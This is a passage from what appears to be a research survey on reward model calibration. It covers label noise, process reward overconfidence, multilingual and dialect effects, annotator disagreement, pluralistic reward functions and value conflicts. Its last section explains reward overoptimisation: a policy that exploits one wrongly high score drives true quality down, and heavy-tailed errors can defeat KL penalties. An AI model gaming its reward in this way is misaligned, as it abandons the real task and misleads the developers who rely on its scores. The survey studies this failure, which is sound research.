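| Harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |

An accuracy of 28.5% is far worse than guessing, and the results on ordinary chat would not have revealed the problem. A few hundred labels moved the boundary between refusing and helping in both directions.

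### When a lower calibration error is no improvement

Label noise can make a reward model look better calibrated. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback and tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, entering each pair in both orders as *RewardUQ* does. The flips lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.183 to 0.086, while its accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs stayed at about 94% of its peak.

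Most of this follows from the arithmetic of flipping labels. If 95% of annotators prefer an answer and 30% of the labels are then flipped, the share of labels in its favour drops to 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68%. Even a unanimous preference drops to 70%. A model that fits such labels well will rarely give a confidence above 70%, which limits how overconfident it can be. ECE fell when the model's probabilities moved towards one half, which suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench. But flipping labels does not teach the model which prompts are hard. It also lowers confidence on easy and familiar pairs, where the model may end up underconfident.

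Some papers use "calibrated" in another sense. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's calibrated reward as the share of a base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half. An answer that outscores 90 of 100 sampled answers gets 0.9, whatever its raw score. A reward model is miscalibrated in this sense if its raw scores don't match these percentiles. The calculation uses no human labels, so it can't reveal overconfidence. Even if all 100 answers are about equally good, the highest-scoring one gets a value close to 1.

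### Process reward models on harder problems

The clearest evidence of overconfidence on harder material comes from process reward models, which score unfinished solutions step by step. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct final answer from that point. Researchers can check this by having the language model complete the solution many times from each step and counting how often it succeeds. They can't get this frequency from comparison data with one label per pair.

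In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this with a leading open process reward model for maths and six language models as solvers. They treat MATH500 problems as familiar to the reward model and the harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions as unfamiliar. The table also gives the average calibration error (ACE), which counts every bin equally regardless of its size. "Solved" is the success rate of a single attempt.

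| Solver | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE | AIME solved | AIME ECE | AIME ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 8% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The ECE was higher on AIME for five of the six solvers. Park and colleagues also report the squared error and a version of it that counts only overestimates, a measure that *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses too. Overestimates account for 71 to 92% of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the solver, and at least 96% on AIME.

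Park and colleagues also conclude that the overestimation is worse for weaker solvers. This broadly holds on MATH500, but on AIME it depends on the metric. The weakest solver has the largest error by ACE but the smallest by ECE, probably because most of its attempts at AIME problems looked so poor that they got low scores, which were roughly right. The high scores were badly wrong, but there were too few of them to raise the ECE much.

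Some of this overconfidence has causes other than rare data. The process reward model has no information about which language model will finish the solution, although the chance of success depends on it. If a half-finished proof leads to a correct answer 80% of the time with one solver and 20% with another, no single score can be right for both. AIME problems are also harder than MATH500 problems, as well as less familiar, and a reward model whose scores vary too little with difficulty would overestimate success on hard problems even if it had been trained on thousands of them.

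Overestimates of this kind matter when developers use the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts. That is 16 attempts if p is 25%, but only 2 if p is 90%. When Park and colleagues set the number of attempts from the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per problem and solved 23% of MATH500. With a fixed 64 attempts per problem, it solved 48%. After they recalibrated the process reward model, Llama-3.2-1B solved 46% with about two thirds as many attempts as the fixed 64.

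### Languages, dialects and cultures

Developers train reward models mainly on English, so testing them in other languages is another way to study rarity. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and compared the results with those in English. On average, reward models that output a score lost more than 8% of their performance, while general language models prompted to act as judges lost 3%. The losses varied greatly by language. One Bradley-Terry reward model scored 75.5% in Portuguese and 60.5% in Greek. Models generally performed better in languages with more available text and on better translations.

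Accuracy drops less on dialects. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules to convert 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The conversion rules may have contributed to the drop. All 17 models gave higher average scores to the mainstream version of the converted texts, but 11 of them favoured the African American Language version when the texts were written by people and scored without a prompt.

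A reward model can become less accurate without becoming overconfident. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 72% and its confidence falls by the same amount, its scores are less useful but its calibration is no worse. Neither paper's headline results can show whether confidence fell along with accuracy or stayed the same.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured accuracy and confidence separately, though not for reward models. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a question, such as whether a request is harmful. Software often acts on these probabilities directly, for example by passing a case to a person when confidence is below some threshold. The authors compared the same items in English and 13 other languages. These are some of the changes relative to English, in percentage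 points and averaged over the models:

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy above a threshold that gives 95% in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 2.3 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 93.8% |
| All 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 92.6% |

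Confidence fell outside English, but only about half as much as accuracy. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. The models were overconfident by just 0.4 points on average in English, so most of the overconfidence in other languages was new. The averages are small, but overconfidence grew by 11.6 points on safety questions in Swahili and by 8.4 points on knowledge questions in Tamil. It hardly grew on reasoning.

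The underlying language model made a large difference. All eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7. Overconfidence rose by 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 group and by 1.5 points in models built on Gemma 4. This fits the idea that features from pretraining can make up for missing labels. A language's rarity in the comparison data may therefore be a poor guide to calibration, because the features for that language may be good or bad for other reasons.

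The choice of translator can distort such tests. Du and colleagues tested the models on the same items from two benchmarks, translated once by humans and once by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and overconfidence was lower. Evaluations that use language-model translations may therefore understate the problem. Older machine translation doesn't necessarily do the same. Across their whole test set, accuracy fell by 5.3 points on items already machine-translated in other benchmarks, 4.1 on human translations and 0.6 on their own language-model translations. These groups contain different tasks and languages, so the comparison is only suggestive. LeVine and colleagues and Gureja and colleagues both used conventional translation software, which could have garbled the answers and exaggerated the drops they found.

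*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested four language models on a translated multiple-choice exam. ECE was 6 to 19 points higher in languages with little available text than in those with plenty. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions rooted in particular cultures. When the models reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20 to 50% of the time. Both studies measured a model's confidence in its own answers. Recalling an obscure fact may be much harder than recognising the better of two answers, so we can infer little about reward models from the size of these errors.

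### Calibration by training frequency

None of these studies compares a reward model's calibration on prompts that resemble many examples in its training data with its calibration on prompts that resemble few. They use translation, dialect and difficulty as substitutes for rarity, but each also changes something else, which can mislead. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), for example, language models were better at judging pairs of answers in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, although Italian has less text on the web. The paper suggests that similarity to English may matter as well as the amount of data.

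A direct measurement would need access to the training comparisons, which developers don't always release, and many new labels for rare prompts. With 100 labelled comparisons in a frequency band, an accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, which is several times the average growth in overconfidence that Du and colleagues found in any language. Reducing the margin to 2.7 points, the growth they found in Tamil, would take about 1,000 labelled comparisons in each band.

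## Contested prompts and conflicting values

On a contested prompt, a reward model can be overconfident even with unlimited comparisons, because developers often ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A majority of five annotators will then favour A 68% of the time. If the training data contain thousands of similar pairs, each judged by its own panel of five, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence is 68%. That confidence is calibrated to the majority votes of five-person panels, but it overstates the 60% chance that any one person prefers A.

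Hiring more annotators makes this worse:

| Annotators per pair | Chance that the majority favours A | Margin the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.8 |
| 11 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

The same arithmetic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups whose members each have a better than even chance of being right. If they err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. This helps when annotators are checking a fact, such as the date of a battle. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines calibration for such questions: if votes split 60/20/10/10 among four options, the most popular option should be correct on 60% of the questions with that split. A matter of taste has no correct option, so the best a reward model can do is output the split.

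In principle, developers can fix this simply by training on the share of annotators who chose A, known as a soft label, or by treating each annotator's choice as a separate comparison. If 60% of annotators prefer A, both methods minimize the loss at a predicted probability of 60%, regardless of the panel's size. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends this approach, arguing that the annotators' distribution estimates the true probabilities much better than any single vote does.

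Test data also need to record how people split, not just which answer most of them chose. If people split 60/40 on each of 100 prompts and a benchmark stores only the majority choice of 101 annotators, a reward model that gives 60% to the more popular answer will match the stored choice on about 98 prompts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore about 0.38. A model that gives 98% has an ECE of about zero, so it scores better despite being overconfident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of whether one sentence implies another. If people split 62/25/13 among the three possible labels, the standard ECE treats a model that gives 62% to the most popular label as underconfident.

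### What annotators disagree about

The best evidence on how often this matters comes from *Diverging Preferences* (2025), for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could declare a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators grading each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Its standard release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on that release learns from few of the most contested comparisons.

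Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Contested prompts are common, so a developer who looks for overconfidence only on rare prompts will miss most contested ones.

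The authors then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
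| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements have little to do with morality. In one example from MultiPref, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Disagreements about safety and refusals were frequent only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic collected to study harmful requests. How often annotators' values conflict therefore depends heavily on where the prompts come from.

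The percentages are rough because the researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, tested them on 50 more, and agreed only moderately about causes. The row for errors also differs from the others because more careful checking could settle those disagreements. If one annotator overlooked a false claim, for example, high confidence in the accurate answer would be justified.

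### Confident scores on divided pairs

To test whether reward models' confidence reflects annotator disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained several on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels averaged 79% confidence when no annotator opposed the majority's choice and 66% when most annotators had declared a tie. It was about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Scale did not help much with ties, since Skywork-Reward, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 76% confidence on pairs that most annotators considered equally good.

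A second type of reward model predicts the 1-to-5 grades directly, so its confidence shows up as the gap between two predicted grades. Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model prompted to act as a judge, which could pick a winner or declare a tie:

| Annotators' judgments | Average gap in predicted grades, HelpSteer2 | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
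| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73% | 65% |
| Mostly a tie | 0.86 | 43% | 52% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 74% | 57% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 76% | 65% |

Both systems responded much more to ties than to disagreement between annotators. The judge picked a winner as often on the most divided pairs as on the agreed ones. The grading model narrowed the score gap on pairs where annotators disagreed, but the gap widened again when annotators felt strongly on both sides.

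Averages can hide a lot of variation, so the paper also measured how well a narrow margin identifies a diverging pair, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn diverging pair has a narrower margin than a randomly drawn agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, so its margins were, if anything, slightly wider on the diverging pairs.

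One likely reason is that people disagree most when two answers are very different. A reward model that has learned to favour detail will give a 356-word answer a large margin over a 53-word one, even though this kind of difference divides annotators.

Training on every annotator's label fixed only part of the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered average confidence from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.458 to 0.438. The model became less confident overall without learning which pairs were contested. Flipping labels at random, as Shen and colleagues did, has a similar effect. The Bradley-Terry formula does not make this result inevitable, because it can represent a 60/40 split with a single score per answer and a margin of 0.4 between the scores. But the model would have to learn from the text of two answers how much people will disagree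 about them, and 10,000 pairs may be too few for that.

Even so, individual labels can improve calibration a good deal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels. They tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and a model that always says 50% gets 0.25. These are the results for a language model with 3 billion parameters:

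| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

On PPE-P, both models trained on majority labels had worse Brier scores than a constant prediction of 50%, which scores 0.25, although they ranked well over half of the pairs correctly. One of them had an accuracy of 57.1% and a Brier score of 0.295. It would have scored 0.245 if it had always given its preferred answer a probability of 57.1%, so its actual score indicates serious overconfidence. Soft labels improved both models' scores, but the model trained on HelpSteer3 still scored worse than 0.25.

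Majority labels did better on RewardBench when the training data came from MultiPref, but worse when it came from HelpSteer3. Condorcet's theorem would predict the MultiPref result, because RewardBench mostly tests pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and a vote filters out individual mistakes. The evidence for this explanation is weak, however, because it doesn't fit the HelpSteer3 result.

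A similar trade-off appears in hate speech detection. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three classifiers on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. On posts where annotators disagreed about hateful versus offensive, accuracy was about 60% with either majority or soft labels, but soft labels reduced average confidence in wrong answers from 71% to 65%. A classifier with a separate output for each annotator reduced it to 50%, but was also less accurate on these posts. If accuracy means agreement with the majority, though, representing minority views does little to improve it.

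### Predicting a spread of opinions

Zhang and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts how much people's opinions of an answer vary. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and treats an annotator's reward as a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution. The difference between the draws for two answers determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. The model computes the probability that the difference falls in each range, and training adjusts the means and standard deviations to fit these probabilities to the annotators' choices.

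Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the difference between their reward draws has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts only 13% ties, with 31% of annotators significantly preferring each answer. A Bradley-Terry model would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases. A developer might not care which answer the policy gives in the first case, but would probably want to know that annotators are split in the second.

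One method flags contested pairs by subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations from the distance between the means. A low result means opinions vary a lot compared with the average difference in quality. Another version of the model predicts the probability of each grade from 1 to 5, and an answer counts as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
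|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each grade | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved the AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. The version with a mean and a standard deviation did this without losing accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.648 means the model still ranks an uncontested pair as more contested than a contested one about 35% of the time. This may be good enough to find the most divisive prompts in a large collection, but not to decide how to handle each one.

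Zhang and colleagues used the grading version to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and checked the 50 most divisive by hand. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and for another 8 the task was unclear.

An earlier way of training these models, which used only the winner of each comparison and ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse, with an accuracy of 53.3% and an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref. Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to scale. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted probability that A beats B unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either. Scale can't be the full explanation, because doubling all the standard deviations would not change which answers look most divisive. In their experiments, the learned means and standard deviations were also strongly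 correlated, so the standard deviation added little information beyond the mean.

Their remedy is to add labels for whether each answer exceeds a low quality standard and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. If 84% of people would put an answer above the low standard and 16% above the high one, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two percentages determine the mean and the standard deviation.

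Adding these labels when training on MultiPref raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% with soft labels alone to between 78% and 82%. The Brier score on PPE-P did not improve. It was 0.236 with soft labels alone and 0.239 to 0.244 in the versions with extra labels that Fang and colleagues report for MultiPref. The extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, and each answer got a single verdict on each standard. Such labels carry information about quality, which would explain the higher accuracy, but they don't record how people disagree.

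### Several reward functions in place of one

Predicting a spread of scores shows that people disagree, but it still leaves the developer with one average score to train on. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces that score with a small collection of reward functions that rank answers differently. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

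Here is an invented example with five equally weighted functions and three requests:

| Reward function | Long or short answer? | Comply or refuse? | List or prose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Comply | List |
| 2 | Long | Comply | Prose |
| 3 | Long | Refuse | Prose |
| 4 | Short | Comply | List |
| 5 | Short | Comply | Prose |
| Share preferring the first option | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Suppose 60% of people want the long answer, 80% want the model to comply and 40% want a list. A collection of reward functions is perfectly calibrated if the same percentages of its functions rank those options higher. Each function's own ranking is certain, so the uncertainty appears only in the split among the functions.

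The functions need not correspond to real groups of people. We could swap the last entries of functions 1 and 3, so that the preference for a refusal is paired with the preference for a list, and every percentage would stay the same. Pooled percentages can't show which opinions go together, and Halpern and colleagues point out that many different populations would produce the same data. They consider this acceptable because they only want to match the percentages. A developer who wants to offer a policy to each real group of users would need to know who gave which label.

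Perfect calibration is impractical, so the paper allows an error ε, the average squared gap between the two shares. It proves that 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough. The proof samples k people at random, as an opinion poll does, and gives each a reward function that matches their preferences. The share of the k who prefer A varies around the true share p with variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error of a random group is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one group has an error no larger than that.

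For ε = 0.05, this gives only five functions, but a squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical gap of 22 percentage points, so a 60/40 split could easily come out as 80/20. By this formula, reducing the typical gap to 10 points takes 25 functions, and reducing it to 5 points takes 100. These numbers are upper limits, and a carefully chosen collection could do better than a random one.

Halpern and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated solution in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for a single prompt with a finite list of answers when the algorithm is given the exact percentage for every pair. An efficient method would solve a classic hard problem, ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards. The proof concerns perfect calibration in the worst case, so it doesn't rule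 out good approximations.

The procedure builds an approximation one model at a time. It trains the first reward model on the annotators' percentages, then calculates how far the model's choices are from those percentages on each pair. It trains the second model on the remaining errors and adjusts the weights of both. It adds further models in the same way, and each requires another training run.

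The experiments used up to eight models based on Llama-3-8B and four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to get a lower error than the best possible single reward function, which would always choose the majority's answer. The gains levelled off at around six models.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. On a 60/40 split, a function that always backs the majority in effect gives 100% to the answer that 60% of people prefer, for a squared error of 0.16. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.4 would have almost no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward functions are better calibrated than one model trained on soft labels. Their advantage is that each can be used to train a separate policy. A system could then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random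 in proportion to its weight.

Small panels also limit what such experiments can measure. With four annotators and a true 60/40 split, the observed percentage varies so much by chance that even a perfect collection would have a measured error of 0.06.

### What happens to unpopular reward functions

A calibrated collection could include reward functions that most people would find repugnant. Halpern and colleagues address this with a disagreement score, the probability that a reward function and a randomly chosen person prefer different answers to a random prompt. They call a function an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score plus a small allowance, where β is at least 2. They prove that a collection can contain no outliers and still be approximately calibrated.

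This definition is of little use when annotators are divided. On an average pair in MultiPref, 63% of annotators chose the majority's answer. Even the reward function that best matches their choices must therefore disagree with them 37% of the time, which puts the threshold for an outlier at twice that, or 74%. A function that always chose the minority's answer would disagree only 63% of the time, so no reward function could count as an outlier on such data.

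The removal procedure in the proof is much less lenient. It ranks the functions by how much they differ from the whole collection and removes the most different ones, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), whether or not they are outliers. With β = 6, that is 20%, or one function in five. If one of five functions represents a consistent minority of 20%, it is the most likely to be removed, and an 80/20 split where it was the only function that disagreed becomes unanimous. The result stays within the error that the theorem allows, but the reward model is now certain about a question on which one person in five disagrees.

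The disagreement score also fails to identify dangerous functions. A function that agrees with the majority on 999 prompts in 1,000 but favours encouraging self-harm on the remaining one would have a score close to the minimum, so outlier removal would keep it. Outlier removal might discard a function that rewards short answers and penalises lists, because that function would often disagree with the majority. The score averages disagreement over prompts, so rare prompts have almost no influence. Removing outliers can therefore exclude harmless minority views while offering little protection from rare but serious harm. Developers worried about particular harms would do better to test each reward function for them directly.

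### Tests that set values against each other

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models from 2023 with survey respondents on controversial topics. The models scored every possible reply to each question. Elle converted these scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the respondents' replies, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On one dataset, the models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The models consistently matched some groups better than others, and the best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

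The first result may reflect the size of the margins more than opinions. Suppose people split 55/45 on a question. A reward model with a margin of 0.1 in favour of the more popular reply gives 52/48 and looks well aligned. Another with a margin of 2 gives 88/12 and looks badly aligned, although it ranks the replies in the same order. Elle's measure therefore partly tests for overconfidence on contested questions, but it can't separate overconfidence from favouring the less popular reply, because it counts both as distance from the respondents.

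A reward model may also inherit leanings from the language model it is built on, rather than learn them from its comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, meaning closeness to others. The underlying language models already differed in the same way. Two reward models could therefore be confident in opposite answers to a question about career and family, even if neither was trained on a relevant comparison.

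Several recent projects construct prompts in which two values conflict, but most test language models rather than reward models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) derives its conflicts from a psychological theory of basic human values, varies the context of each question, and uses another language model to assess the answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generates more than 300,000 value-conflict scenarios and compares the responses of twelve language models.

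*EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can adapt to a particular user's values. It uses answers that reflect different positions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and tries to keep their style and length the same, since differences in length and format cause many ordinary disagreements. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studies which principle prevails when two principles favour different answers. It finds that reward models trained on human comparisons can closely reproduce the annotators' priorities.

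However, a reward model can reproduce priorities by ranking responses correctly, even if its margins aren't calibrated. None of these projects appears to have compared the margins on value conflicts with how a large group of informed people split, so we don't know whether reward models are more overconfident about value conflicts than about disputes over length.

### Disagreements that a rule should settle

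For some prompts, there are good reasons to reject the goal used so far, which is to match the public's split. If 40% of annotators want the model to answer a request for help with a dangerous weapon, it doesn't follow that the model should answer 40% of the time, or that the reward for refusing should be small. Halpern and colleagues themselves accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, but they warn that relying too much on refusals makes a system less useful and that apparently neutral answers can be biased.

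Zhang and colleagues note that some developers already adopt a consistent policy for cases where users disagree, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should, or asking for clarification when the task is unclear. A confident reward model can undermine such a policy. On the most divisive WildBench prompts that involved complying or refusing, the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. A model that asked a clarifying question lost in five of six cases.

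Once a rule applies, annotators decide whether an answer follows it, and a reward model's calibration is measured against that judgment. If the rule is clear, there is usually a correct verdict, so high confidence is appropriate and a majority vote of many annotators is a good way to get accurate labels. A reward model that is 95% confident in a refusal could be well calibrated about what the rule requires even if it is overconfident about what people want.

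Rules still leave many cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications that developers use to guide their models. In scenarios where the twelve language models disagreed strongly, responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* describes how annotators in such cases, like judges, decide for themselves which principle matters more. Their disagreements then enter the training labels again, and a majority vote hides them as before.

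Two papers offer ways to make these decisions more explicit. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that takes the governing principle as part of its input, and reports that ordinary reward models often adapt poorly to principles that were not in their training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores answers on several named dimensions and lets developers change the weight of each one, including on political questions. Developers can examine and debate these weights more easily than a margin of 3.8 that came from a vote, although the weights don't determine what the right balance is.

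A rule seems most suitable where one side's preferred answer could seriously harm someone, and least suitable for disputes over length, format and taste, which are the most common in the data. In these disputes, the policy can often ask the user or follow the prompt's instructions, and a reward model with a small margin will not push it strongly either way.

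## How optimisation turns rare errors into harm

A reward model's mistakes do no harm until someone acts on its scores. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling both favour answers with high scores, including those scored too high by mistake.

### What training does with one wrong score

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. For a single prompt, Zhu and colleagues write this as

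average score under π − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one and KL is the divergence between them. A larger λ means a weaker penalty (λ is 1/β in the earlier notation). The earlier formula for the best policy follows in three steps:

1. Define π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(λ r(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(a) = (1/λ) × [log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z].
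3. Substitute this into the objective, which becomes (1/λ) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

Take three answers with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and suppose that the starting policy hardly ever writes the third. With λ = 1, the formula gives:

| Answer | True reward | Starting policy | Trained on correct scores | Trained with answer 3 scored 6 |
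|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.5% | 72.7% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 49.5% | 26.7% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| Average true reward | | 0.495 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

One wrong score on an answer that made up 1% of the output leaves the policy worse than before training. A score of 6 is small compared with the infinite margins that a few unanimous labels can produce. With an infinite score, the policy would give only answer 3, however strong the penalty.

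With the score of 6, the outcome depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Probability of answer 3 | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 69% | 4.35 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 5.99 | 0.002 |

As training continues, the average score keeps rising, while true reward peaks at about 0.55 and then collapses. This pattern is called overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues also saw it in language models. When they trained policies with PPO against conventionally fitted reward models, true quality, as estimated by a larger reward model, began to fall within a few thousand steps.

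The penalty protects against errors on answers that the starting policy rarely produces, but the protection grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. With λ = 1, an error of 4.6 points offsets a starting probability of 1 in 100, and an error of 13.8 points offsets a probability of 1 in a million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that penalising KL divergence from the starting policy can fail completely as a protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Suppose answers scoring above a high threshold t have probability q under the starting policy, and training raises that probability to α. The average score rises by about αt, and the divergence is about α × log(α/q). If q shrinks exponentially as t grows, the divergence grows roughly in proportion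 to the gain in score. If q shrinks more slowly, a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence, while its answers are no better than the starting policy's.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. For one of the models, they also ran an automated search for high-scoring text. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of true quality, and they doubt this holds in practice.

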